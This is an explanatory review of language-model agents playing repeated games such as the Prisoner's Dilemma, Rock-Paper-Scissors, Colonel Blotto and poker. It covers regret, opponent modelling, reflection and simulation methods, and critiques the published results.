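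The researchers tested whether the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, which would mean that average regret per round falls. They used six types of two-player game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 20 runs of each, as well as 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games. In most cases regret did grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was often lower than that of standard learning algorithms.

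These results don't show that the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma well, even though they are good by the usual measure, external regret. Defecting always scores higher than cooperating in a single round, so a model can keep its external regret low only by rarely cooperating. The prompt also encouraged defection by showing the models what defecting would have scored in each round but not how the other players would have responded later. Perfect reasoning from this information could easily lead a model to defect.

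Park and colleagues also tested the models on sequences of losses without other players. In a 500-round test with random losses, they gave GPT-4o only the total loss for each action, to keep the prompt short. Its regret grew roughly in proportion to *t*^0.85, compared with *t*^0.60 for a standard algorithm. At these rates, the average regret per round falls by about 60% between the first round and the last for GPT-4o and by about 92% for the algorithm, so GPT-4o was learning, but slowly.

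Such totals can hide a pattern. In one test, the better of two actions alternated for a time, and then one action became permanently better. GPT-4 did better than the standard algorithms when it had the full record, but much worse when it had only totals. An agent that condenses its history into a short lesson may also lose such a pattern.

GPT-4 failed in two cases. In one, the better action alternated, but the losses varied in size, which obscured the pattern. In the other, after GPT-4 gave its probabilities, the program assigned the maximum loss to whichever action was more likely. Over 20 runs of each case, the researchers could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The second case is harsher than a game with simultaneous moves, where no opponent sees the agent's probabilities before choosing.

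Park and colleagues trained small models specifically to reduce regret, and these models could manage both cases. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this training to *swap regret*, which compares an agent's result with what it would have earned under the best rule for swapping its actions. The rule may replace several actions at once, for instance by playing Paper wherever the agent had played Rock, and Rock wherever it had played Scissors. The paper also describes regret minimisation as an unsolved problem for current language models without extra training. Results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not good evidence of how large the problem is for the strongest models of 2026.

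### Can a model correct itself?

Self-reflection relies on a model finding its own mistakes, and studies disagree about how well models can do this without outside help. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) calls the earlier findings mixed, with some studies reporting that models struggle to correct their own reasoning unaided. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a later benchmark, found significant gains both with and without external sources, especially on complex tasks, though the gains were more stable with external sources.

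An agent may not make full use of good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models high-quality feedback over several attempts, but they stopped improving before they reached the level the feedback should have made possible. Several methods of varying the models' answers reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, and the study could not identify the cause.

A model may reach a correct conclusion and still not act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, on choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The model reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the most promising option it had already tried instead of the best one overall. Further training with reinforcement learning reduced the regret of smaller Gemma models. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between reasoning and action in Rock-Paper-Scissors,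 where models predicted the opponent's move but failed to use the prediction.

More recent agents seem to have a related difficulty with changing strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that had ten hours to improve a small language model. They carried out their plans reliably, but each settled on its usual strategy before seeing any results and seldom reconsidered it. When the researchers switched unfinished runs to another strategy, they found that better results had been possible. They did this with only one run per benchmark, and the task was not a game. But an agent that keeps improving how it carries out a bad plan would also do poorly in a repeated game.

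Models can correct some of their mistakes, and reliable outside information helps. The strongest results for reflection in Reflexion and Agent-Pro depended on outside information. Without that check, a written lesson is another guess by the same model that made the mistake, so it would make sense to test the lesson before relying on it, as Hypothetical Minds does with its guesses about the opponent.

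### What a round reveals

A repeated game provides some outside information after every round. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a typical reflection prompt, from a game in which five players announce whether they will choose a cheap or an expensive order and then make their choice. In the example, all five announce the cheap order, but one chooses the expensive one and earns 6.8, while the others earn 1.8 each. The prompt lists every announcement, choice and payoff, along with the agent's trust in each player on a scale from 1 to 5.

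An agent can learn from this with certainty that the player broke its word. It can't learn whether the player would have kept its word if the others had treated it differently in earlier rounds, or how the player would respond to punishment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, an agent that knows the payoff table and sees the opponent's move can calculate exactly what its other action would have earned in that round. That is enough to calculate external regret. To calculate policy regret, the agent also has to know what the opponent would have done in later rounds, which the record does not contain. This matters for the Reflective Hypothetical Mind because it has a module for calculating regret.

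An agent can estimate what other choices would have earned by experimenting, which loses points, or by using its model of the opponent. Suppose both players have cooperated for five rounds, earning the agent 30 points. The agent should regret cooperating if it believes the opponent always cooperates, because always defecting would then have earned 50 points, but it should be glad it cooperated if it believes the opponent plays tit-for-tat, because defecting would then have earned only 18. Both beliefs fit the record, so the value of the agent's reflection depends on whether its hypothesis about the opponent is right.

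## What happens when hypotheses, reflection and policy adaptation are combined?

The Reflective Hypothetical Mind adds two modules to Hypothetical Minds. One calculates how much the agent lost by its last move, and the other changes the agent's strategy. Liu and colleagues report that this agent had the highest average scores in three of their four games, while plain GPT-4o did about as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the formula the agent uses to compare strategies always favours defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can't explain how the agent returned to cooperation.

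### The loop of mutual defection

Liu and colleagues argue that Hypothetical Minds can predict its opponent but has no systematic way of changing its strategy in response. Their main example is the loop of mutual defection that starts when the agent defects against tit-for-tat in the first round. They add that early mistakes can grow because the model's past output is part of its prompt. A bad move or guess from round one is still there in round five, and the model may treat it as evidence.

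Scoring hypotheses doesn't break this loop. The opponent is copying the agent's last move, but while the agent keeps defecting, the hypothesis that the opponent always defects predicts its moves just as well. To get out of the loop, the agent has to work out how the opponent would respond to cooperation.

The original agent may not have had this problem. In Melting Pot, Cross and colleagues' agent scored higher against tit-for-tat than any other agent they tested. It averaged 46.7 against a noisy tit-for-tat, which occasionally defects by accident, while no other language-model agent averaged more than 42.0. It did much worse against grim trigger, scoring 31.6. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat treat a steady cooperator the same way, so the agent must have defected against grim trigger in some episodes. It apparently started conflicts but could end them if the opponent forgave defections.

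The prompts may explain why the two papers disagree. Cross and colleagues instructed their agent to infer how the other player's strategy "is affected by your plays" and to consider long-term consequences. Liu and colleagues did not publish their prompts, so we don't know whether their version of the agent had similar instructions.

The opening defection probably doesn't come from GPT-4o itself. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) had GPT-4o play the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma 20 times under each of several wordings. With the standard payoffs, it never defected when the actions were called "cooperate" and "defect", whether or not the prompt named the game. With neutral labels, it defected in one of 20 runs when it reasoned first and in five of 20 when it didn't.

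A scaffold could make the model less cooperative by making it reason more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first reasoned in 15 steps. The game had a single round, so the model had no future cooperation to protect. In Ong's repeated game, reasoning seemed to reduce defection, although the difference was only four runs.

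### Three modules

The first module generates and scores hypotheses in the same way as Hypothetical Minds, but it differs when several hypotheses have been validated. Cross and colleagues use the one with the highest value, while Liu and colleagues' agent expects the move that most of the three highest-valued hypotheses predict.

Voting can correct individual errors. If three hypotheses are each right 85% of the time in a two-action game and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. The actual gain is probably smaller because the same model writes all three from the same history. Each vote counts equally, whether the hypothesis has a value of 0.71 or 0.99. In games with more than two actions, the three hypotheses can predict three different moves, and Liu and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. In a ten-round game, voting can't begin before round six.

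The second module, self-reflection, runs after every round. If the agent played *a* and the opponent played *b*, its regret is

Regret(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a\**, *b*) − *u*(*a*, *b*),

where *u* is the agent's payoff and *a\** is the best reply to *b*. This is external regret for a single round, so it ignores how the opponent would have reacted later.

The third module, policy adaptation, keeps a set of candidate strategies and gives each strategy *π* a score:

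*U*(*π*) = (1 − *λ*) E[*u*(*π*, *b*)] − *λ* Regret(*π*, *b*)

Here E[*u*(*π*, *b*)] is the strategy's average payoff against the moves that the best hypothesis predicts. The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and is supposed to balance looking ahead against learning from the past. The agent keeps its current strategy if it produces "stable gains", such as rising payoffs or falling regret. Otherwise, it switches to another candidate or has the language model write a new one. Liu and colleagues do not state the value of *λ*, how long a gain must last to count as stable, or whether a program or the language model calculates the scores.

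### What the formula recommends

If both parts of the formula use the same predicted moves, *λ* has no effect on which strategy wins. Regret is the best payoff available against a move minus the strategy's own payoff, so the formula simplifies to

*U*(*π*) = E[*u*(*π*, *b*)] − *λ* E[best payoff against *b*].

The last term is the same for every strategy, so changing *λ* raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

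| Predicted move | *λ* | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Defecting leads by four points if the agent expects cooperation and by two if it expects defection.

Liu and colleagues also describe the regret term as depending on the agent's accumulated reflections, so they may have meant regret against the opponent's past moves. In that case, *λ* would matter, because it would set the balance between past and predicted moves. This could protect the agent from a bad prediction. But defecting would still score higher in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has the higher payoff whichever move the opponent makes.

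The formula could favour cooperation if each strategy were a plan for all the remaining rounds and the hypothesis predicted how the opponent would react. Suppose the agent and tit-for-tat have both defected in round two. The agent would earn 36 points by cooperating in all eight remaining rounds, compared with 16 by defecting in all of them, even though this version of tit-for-tat always defects in round ten. Liu and colleagues do not discount later payoffs, which would suit this calculation. But they define regret with the opponent's move held fixed, and their convergence theorem describes the final policy as a best response within a single round.

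A measure of regret that accounts for the opponent's reactions might help. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues report that minimising their version of this measure can also lead to more cooperative play in games such as the Stag Hunt.

### Results in four games

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for every agent and averaged five runs against each opponent. They compared their agent with Reflexion, with plain GPT-4o and with two versions of Hypothetical Minds, one that tested one hypothesis at a time and one that tested three. They present the scores as bar charts without stating the averages, so the table shows only which agent came first.

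| Game | Rounds | Opponents | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | Surrender, always defect, tit-for-tat | Reflective Hypothetical Mind |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | Grim trigger, cooperative language model, human-like language model | Plain GPT-4o |
| Battle of the Sexes | 10 | Alternation, always B, cooperative language model, human-like language model | Reflective Hypothetical Mind against most or all |
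| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 20 | Copies the last move, cycles through the moves, always Rock, always Paper, always Scissors | Reflective Hypothetical Mind |
| Colonel Blotto | 30 | Cycles through divisions of its troops | Reflective Hypothetical Mind |

### Prisoner's Dilemma

Plain GPT-4o did best against three of the six opponents, and Liu and colleagues accept that it plays this game well without help. The Reflective Hypothetical Mind did best against three opponents, but two of them, always-defect and Surrender, reward constant defection. Surrender does so because it cooperates permanently once the agent has defected in return. These two results show that the agent defects when it should, but they have little to do with restoring cooperation.

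Tit-for-tat is the more relevant opponent. An agent earns 54 points against this version by always cooperating, and can earn more only by defecting in at least one of the last two rounds. Plain GPT-4o had the best score against grim trigger, so it probably cooperated for most of that game. It faced the same early moves from tit-for-tat, so it probably cooperated for most of that game too. If it cooperated throughout the game against tit-for-tat, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind can only have beaten its score by defecting near the end.

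The evidence that the Reflective Hypothetical Mind breaks the loop of mutual defection is a plot of example play against tit-for-tat, in which it settles into cooperation while Hypothetical Minds keeps defecting. Liu and colleagues describe Hypothetical Minds both as oscillating and as persistently defecting. The difference matters because an agent that defects every other round, starting with the first, earns 50 points against tit-for-tat, while one that always defects earns 28.

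None of the experiments starts every agent with the same mistake and measures how long each takes to recover. Without such a test, an agent may look good at recovering because it made fewer or less damaging mistakes. Suitable opponents for this test already exist. Akata and colleagues used a player that defects once and then always cooperates. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in round one and then copies the other player, is among the 13 programs in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

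### Battle of the Sexes

Liu and colleagues attribute their agent's success in the Battle of the Sexes to combining opponent modelling with reflection. They write that the agent did best against all four opponents, although they write "most" in the caption of their chart.

They present the alternating opponent as an adversary trying to disrupt coordination. But Akata and colleagues used the same pattern to imitate people taking turns, and their program even started with the other player's preferred option.

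According to Liu and colleagues, their agent recognised the pattern and then "locks onto a consistent choice". Taken literally, this would be the same failure as GPT-4's, which always chose its favourite option and so matched this opponent in only half the rounds. If the agent did coordinate in nearly every round, it must have been switching between options.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline in which the model predicts the opponent's move before choosing its own. Adding that step greatly improved GPT-4's coordination in experiments by Akata and colleagues. Prediction alone might therefore produce some of the lead over plain GPT-4o, without hypotheses, votes or regret.

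### Rock-Paper-Scissors

The Reflective Hypothetical Mind scored highest against all five opponents in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But Hypothetical Minds scored about the same against the three that never change their move, so opponent modelling seems to be enough for those.

Regret calculated with the opponent's move held fixed is more useful in Rock-Paper-Scissors than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that always chooses Rock doesn't react to anything, so the move that would have won the last round will also win the next one. But an agent that chooses its moves this way will tie every round after the first against an opponent that cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors. After seeing Rock, for example, the agent plays Paper, but so does the opponent.

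Against the opponent that copies the agent's last move, the results of the same rule depend on the first round. If the agent wins or ties that round, it alternates between wins and ties from then on. If it loses the first round, it loses all the others too, for example by playing Rock, Scissors, Paper while the opponent plays Paper, Rock, Scissors. To do well against both this opponent and the cycling one, the agent has to predict the next move instead of replying to the last one.

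Liu and colleagues argue that Hypothetical Minds did worse because it predicts moves accurately but fails to act on its predictions. In the earlier follow-up to Hypothetical Minds, which also used GPT-4o, the agent mostly played well once it had the right hypothesis but often failed to come up with one, which suggests a different cause. The added modules may have helped by prompting the model to drop a bad hypothesis sooner, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often each agent's hypotheses were correct.

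### Colonel Blotto

Liu and colleagues kept three battlefields in Colonel Blotto and increased the number of troops from three to six. The Reflective Hypothetical Mind scored highest at every troop count, and its lead grew with the number of troops. Reflexion and plain GPT-4o fell to nearly random play.

The games are smaller than Liu and colleagues suggest, because their figures for the number of allocations count pairs of allocations. A player dividing *s* troops among three fields has (*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)/2 options, which grows roughly with the square of *s*, not exponentially as they say. Even with six troops, there are only 28 options, and a program could easily check them all.

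The only opponent in this game repeats a fixed cycle of divisions, whatever the agent plays. The agent needs to learn the cycle and find one winning reply to each division in it. How hard this is depends on the cycle, which Liu and colleagues do not describe. With six troops, 15 of the 28 divisions beat (6, 0, 0), but only the three arrangements of (3, 3, 0) beat (2, 2, 2). A program that recorded the opponent's moves could win every round once it had seen the whole cycle. The results show that the scaffold helps GPT-4o with this kind of task, but they don't show that the agent could handle a very large game or an opponent that adapts.

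### Why might the agent cooperate again?

One possible explanation is the rule for changing strategy. Once both players are defecting, the agent's payoff falls from 10 to 2 and stays there. If the agent doesn't count this as a stable gain, it has to try something else, which in a game with two actions will usually include cooperating. It could return to cooperation this way without understanding its opponent. But its first cooperative move would earn 0, so it would have to cooperate for another round before its payoff rose to 6.

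The language model might also make inferences that aren't part of the formula. If its prompt contains the hypothesis that the opponent copies the agent's last move, the model can infer in writing that cooperating now will lead the opponent to cooperate in the next round.

Changing the wording of the prompt, without adding a reflection module, could also change whether GPT-4 cooperated. When the prompt mentioned possible mistakes, GPT-4 forgave the player that defects once. Akata and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that it did so in round three. When the prompt instead stated exactly how this player would behave, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most against that player.

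GPT-4o may also associate the game with cooperation. In one test, Ong swapped the payoffs so that "defect" became the cooperative action, but GPT-4o still chose "cooperate" in the first round of every run when the prompt named the game. In its written reasoning, it cited tit-for-tat as a common approach. If Liu and colleagues' prompts named the game, this association could have affected both plain GPT-4o and the agents with scaffolds.

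Reflection alone seems a less likely explanation. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reconsider its first decision in the public goods game, its likelihood of cooperating fell by 57.7%. Reflection could work differently in a repeated game, where earlier rounds can show that mutual defection is lowering the model's score. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the prompt the same and removing only the regret calculation.

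### Which module helped?

Liu and colleagues credit reflection for the return to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and policy adaptation for the results in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Their experiments can't separate the two effects, because the Reflective Hypothetical Mind has both modules and the versions of Hypothetical Minds have neither. Reflexion has a reflection step, but it has no opponent model and writes reviews instead of calculating regret. Adding the modules probably also gives the language model more text and more chances to reason, which could improve its play regardless of what the modules calculate.

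Small differences between the agents may be due to chance, since there were only five runs per opponent and neither the text nor the captions report how much the runs varied. For example, an agent that always cooperates against grim trigger earns 60 points, but if it defected throughout one of the five runs, its average would fall to 53.6, which could easily change the ranking. Cross and colleagues also used five runs for each scenario, but they published standard errors, code and their main prompts.

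The widening lead in Colonel Blotto is harder to explain by chance, because it appears at four sizes of the game. But that comparison used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Several newer models find patterns in an opponent's play without a scaffold, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether their modules would help such a model.

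## What other ways are there to model an opponent, and how do they compare?

Hypothetical Minds and the Reflective Hypothetical Mind describe an opponent in a sentence and test that description against the opponent's moves. Other designs have the language model reason from the opponent's point of view, keep a profile of each player, draw a diagram of how the opponent decides, or play out the rest of the game against an imitation of the opponent. All of them did better than simpler agents in their designers' own experiments, but those experiments used different games. The broadest direct comparison, from September 2026, was too small to rank the best agents.

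### Thinking about what the other player thinks

In a well-known guessing game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. If the others pick at random, they average about 50, so 40 is a good choice. If the others reason this way and pick 40, 32 is better, and if they anticipate that and pick 32, about 26 is better still. Economists call this reasoning *level-k thinking*, where *k* is the number of steps.

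In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 take these steps one at a time. At level 1, GPT-4 simply chooses a number. At level 2, a program first calls GPT-4 once per opponent to predict that player's move from their past choices, then calls it again with these predictions to get its own move. At level 3, each simulated opponent first predicts everyone else's moves in the same way. With five players, the published algorithm makes 5 calls per move at level 2, 21 at level 3 and 85 at level 4.

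In each test, one agent played ten games of ten rounds against four players that all used the same method. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, the level-2 agent won 65% of rounds, and GPT-4 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting won 42%. (The paper gives the GPT-4 average as 32%, which does not match its individual results.) A version that predicted the others' numbers within a single answer won 40%, so adding a prediction did not by itself raise the win rate. Predictions made in separate calls were also more accurate than those made within a single answer.

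Reasoning further ahead does not always help. Against level-2 opponents, moving from level 2 to level 3 raised the agent's win rate from 52% to 60%. Against plain GPT-4, it lowered the win rate from 82% to 77%. These differences are small for ten games, but they fit the theory that a player should think exactly one step further than its opponent. K-Level Reasoning includes no way to estimate the opponent's level, so the designer has to choose the agent's level in advance.

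*Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses similar reasoning in the small poker game Leduc Hold'em. After each hand, GPT-4 describes how the opponent tends to bet with each card, and in the next hand it uses this description to estimate the opponent's card. It then lists several plans, predicts how the opponent would respond to each plan with each possible card, and chooses the plan with the best estimated chance of winning.

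Guo and colleagues call this *first-order* theory of mind. In the *second-order* version, GPT-4 also describes how its own betting looks to an opponent who can't see its card. This matters for bluffing, because raising with a weak card works only if the opponent takes the raise as a sign of strength.

Over 100 hands against DMC, a program trained by reinforcement learning, the agent lost 72 chips without an opponent model and 26 with first-order reasoning. With second-order reasoning it won 24. It also beat two other trained programs but lost 22 chips to CFR+, which plays close to an equilibrium. A single hand can be worth up to 14 chips, so the smaller totals could be luck. As a check, Guo and colleagues had the agent play each of 50 deals from both seats. It won 47 chips from DMC and lost 15 to CFR+.

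The second-order agent also raised more often than the other two versions. Raising often is profitable against a program that folds too many hands, even if the agent hasn't worked out what the program believes. The experiment therefore shows that the longer prompt improved play, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 won by reasoning about beliefs.

### A profile for each player

When an agent faces several opponents, its guesses about them must also be consistent. Hypothetical Minds keeps separate hypotheses for each player but never checks them against one another. *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Zhang and Lu, 2025) adds such a check to an agent called EMO.

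One of the test games is Who Is the Undercover. Four of the five players receive the same word, such as "manga", and the fifth receives a similar one, such as "animation". The players don't know which group they are in. They take turns describing their word and then vote on who has the different word.

GPT-4 guesses each opponent's word and role, criticises the guess and revises it. A module called the central validator then reviews all the guesses together. If GPT-4 has guessed that two players are the undercover player, at least one guess must be wrong, so the validator sends the guesses back for revision. The agent then receives a summary and decides what to say.

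Yu and colleagues tested whether separate profiles help by comparing EMO with a version that used one shared model for all the opponents. They ran each version with five prompting methods in both roles, playing 100 games per combination. EMO won more often in nine of the ten comparisons, and its average win rate was 40%, against 36% for the shared model. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a small real advantage.

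EMO's models describe what an opponent is hiding but include little about how the opponent will behave. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are too vague for planning by simulation. EMO is also less useful in a two-player game, because the validator has no other profiles to compare.

### A diagram of the opponent's decisions

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents the opponent as a *structural causal model*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. At first, an arrow runs directly from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the language model explains why the opponent might have acted as it did, and a second call turns the explanation into a causal chain. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a chain might run from the agent's last move to the opponent's adjustment and then to its next move. The program counts how often each intermediate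 step comes up, merges steps that mean the same thing and drops the rarest.

The language model predicts the next move by working through the diagram one step at a time. The prompt for each step includes similar examples from earlier rounds. The program saves these examples only from rounds in which the final prediction was correct.

The diagram itself is not tested this way. A step stays in if the language model proposes it often, whether or not it leads to correct predictions. GPT-4o kept concluding that the copying bot was trying to beat its last move, and a mistake like that would become a permanent part of the diagram. The saved examples reduce this risk, but Hypothetical Minds is stricter, since it scores every hypothesis on new moves. Cao and colleagues also caution that the arrows show dependencies inferred from observed play, not verified causes.

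One paper compared its agent with K-Level Reasoning, using GPT-4o, in the guessing game and in an auction where players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought.

| Agent | Guessing game, rounds won | Auction, rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| SOM | 53% | 7.8 |
| K-Level Reasoning | 45% | 7.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 35% | 5.8 |
| Reflexion | 34% | 5.2 |

K-Level Reasoning did slightly better than SOM against plain GPT-4o in the guessing game, winning 84% of rounds to SOM's 80%. SOM had a much larger lead, 64% to 42%, against groups of players that used a mixture of methods. One would expect this if K-Level Reasoning does well only when its fixed assumption about its opponents is right.

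Cao and colleagues also added the parts of their agent one by one. A diagram with only direct arrows reduced the error in GPT-4o's predictions from 43% to 30% and raised its win rate from 4% to 19%. Adding intermediate steps reduced the error only to 27% but raised the win rate to 51%. Small improvements in prediction may matter a lot in this game, or the extra reasoning may also have helped the agent choose its own number.

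Another advantage of an explicit model is that one agent can give it to another. Llama 3 8B, which is much weaker than GPT-4o, used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and won 7% of rounds against a GPT-4o opponent. It won 31% when it used the diagram and examples that a GPT-4o agent had built while playing the same opponent.

### Playing out the rest of the game

An agent often needs to know how its opponent would respond to an untried move. It can find out without risking points if a second language model plays the opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to repeated negotiation.

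In the first game, a buyer and a seller exchange up to ten messages about the price of an item. The item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, so a deal divides 20 points between them. If they don't agree, both get nothing. In the second game, each player has plenty of a resource that the other values more, so both can gain by trading. Each negotiation is one round of the repeated game, and the players remember earlier rounds.

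Memory alone did little to raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's earnings. When two copies played the buyer-seller game 20 times, they mostly earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The researchers also tried seven fixed prompts, including ones that made the model act desperate, insist on fairness or care only about its own payoff, but none did best against all the others.

#### Smooth fictitious play

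The design follows *smooth fictitious play*. In ordinary fictitious play, the player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to their frequencies, so its moves are predictable. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent who knows the method can calculate the player's next move and beat it every time.

Smooth fictitious play prevents this by adding noise. In round *t*, the player chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

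E[*r*(*a*, *b*)] + *ηₜ ε*(*a*),

where the first term is the action's average reward against the opponent's past actions *b*, and *ε*(*a*) is a random number drawn separately for each action. The weight *ηₜ* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, so by round 100 it is a tenth of its value in round one. With this schedule, the player's expected external regret after *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*, whatever the opponent does. Regret per round therefore approaches zero. But this guarantee covers only external regret, so it does not prevent a loop of mutual defection with tit-for-tat.

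#### From counting to imitation

Neither step works directly in a conversation. Players rarely write exactly the same message twice, so there are no useful frequencies to count, and no program can compare every possible reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues use language models to approximate both steps:

1. **Forming a belief.** An auxiliary language model reads all the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and then writes the reply it expects from the opponent. If it is unsure, its instructions are to assume the best outcome for the agent.
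2. **Choosing a response.** The agent thinks of several strategies, five by default, and writes a message for each. For every message, the program simulates the rest of the negotiation, with the agent's own model on one side and the auxiliary model on the other. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

The second step is a form of *best-of-N* selection, in which a model produces *N* candidates and keeps the best. The agent repeats this step at every turn.

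The optimistic instruction encourages the agent to explore. If the agent assumed that an untested offer would fail, it would never make the offer and never learn otherwise. But early simulations may be too favourable. The agent leaves out the noise that smooth fictitious play adds, because the language models' answers already vary. Nobody has proved that the regret guarantee for smooth fictitious play holds for this approximation.

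Errors in the imitation add up over a negotiation but do not multiply. Suppose the auxiliary model gets the probability of any set of replies wrong by at most 5 percentage points at each of the opponent's five turns. The expected reward of any plan is then wrong by at most 25% of the maximum. Choosing the plan that does best in simulation can cost up to twice as much, because the simulation may overrate one plan and underrate a better one. (The published theorem leaves out this factor of two.)

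#### What simulation adds

The table shows how much each method gained over a plain agent in the buyer-seller game against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is an average of ten runs, with a reported margin of about 1 to 3. The figures have no stated units in the paper, so they are useful only for comparing methods.

| Agent's model and role | A judge picks a message | Simulation within one answer | Separate opponent model |
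|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

The separate opponent model produced the largest gain in every row, but its lead varied. For Qwen3 as the seller, writing several messages and having a model judge them produced nearly all of the gain without any simulation. For Qwen3 as the buyer, simulation more than doubled the gain. Asking the agent to imagine both sides in a single answer usually worked less well, even though that answer could contain the same steps.

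The range of candidates also mattered. Llama 3.3's gain as the seller disappeared (−1.3 instead of +14.7) when it produced five messages by repeated sampling rather than from five different strategies. Hypothetical Minds had a similar difficulty with hypotheses, since choosing well among candidates helps little if they are all poor.

There is also evidence that the auxiliary model learned about its particular opponent. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how often it picked the same message that a simulation with the real opponent would have picked, and its accuracy rose over successive negotiations. The agent also outperformed opponents that used three other ways of learning from experience, one of which was adapted from EMO and involved guessing the other side's cost or budget.

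Simulation used many more tokens, though. With four candidates, the Gemini agent used about 11 times as many as the plain agent. With ten, it used about 29 times as many but did hardly any better than with four.

The simulation stops when the current negotiation ends, so it can predict how an opponent will answer a demanding offer, but not whether the offer will make the opponent less generous next time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players move at once and the round ends, so the agent would have no reply to simulate and defecting would always look best. The agent would have to simulate several future rounds to discover that tit-for-tat retaliates.

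### Starting from an equilibrium

Chen and colleagues argue that language models play badly when they are free to combine predictions, plans and memories as they like. They found three problems in Leduc Hold'em:

- More than 47% of planning steps were unsupported, because the model reversed its assumptions without new evidence. For example, it might assume a certain card for the opponent in one step and a different one in the next.
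- Given the same situation repeatedly, the model put the probability of the same opponent move anywhere from 10% to 90%.
- Most of the variation in the model's decisions came from irrelevant earlier hands in its prompt.

The first figure may overstate the problem, because a careful player also considers one possible card and then another. The second figure is more worrying for agents like Suspicion-Agent, which choose their moves using probabilities the language model estimates.

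SAGE, the agent that Chen and colleagues designed in response, gives the model three pieces of guidance before each move. The first is a near-equilibrium strategy, which a program calculates in advance by playing the game against itself many times. In Leduc Hold'em, even a perfect opponent could win only about 0.01 chips per hand against this strategy. The prompt might list the strategy's probabilities as 92.4% for checking and 7.6% for betting, which the model can follow or depart from.

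The second is a *soft belief*, a set of probabilities over six types of opponent. The poker types include a very cautious player, a player who calls too often and a "maniac" who bets with almost anything. A program compares the opponent's actions with a profile of each type and calculates

*b*(*z*) = 0.85 × *b*_all(*z*) + 0.15 × *b*_recent(*z*),

where *b*_all(*z*) is the probability of type *z* given every completed game and *b*_recent(*z*) uses only the last ten. If the full record makes the cautious type 60% likely and the last ten games make it 10% likely, the combined belief is 52.5%. The belief therefore changes slowly.

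The third is a short list of *counterfactual hypotheses*, possibilities the model may have overlooked in similar situations against the same opponent. One example is that the opponent might always bid the value of the prize. Unlike Reflexion's lessons, these hypotheses do not recommend an action. The model discards any that don't fit its current belief, but unlike in Hypothetical Minds, no program scores them on later moves.

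A published example shows how the model can misuse a soft belief. SAGE held a jack with a king on the table, where the equilibrium strategy checks 99.3% of the time. SAGE bluffed because the most likely opponent type was the very cautious player, which it expected to fold. It won the hand, but the probability of that type was only 17.6%, barely above the 16.7% that each of the six types would have with no evidence.

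### Eleven agents in three games

Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with ten other agents in three two-player games. In Liar's Dice, the players take turns making higher claims about how many of all the hidden dice show a certain number, until one challenges the other. In Goofspiel, each player has cards numbered 1 to 5 and bids one card for each of five prizes. The prizes are worth 1 to 5 points and appear in random order.

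Every agent played 60 games against each of six styles of opponent, 30 from each seat. All agents that used a language model ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash without its reasoning mode. ReTA looks several moves ahead, and Strategist is a search-based agent that made no language-model calls during these games. The table gives the average payoff per game.

| Agent | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel | Tokens per game |
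|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 | 4,600–15,900 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.817 | 0.472 | 2.836 | 82,000–646,000 |
| Agent-Pro | 0.478 | 0.472 | 1.875 | 32,000–48,000 |
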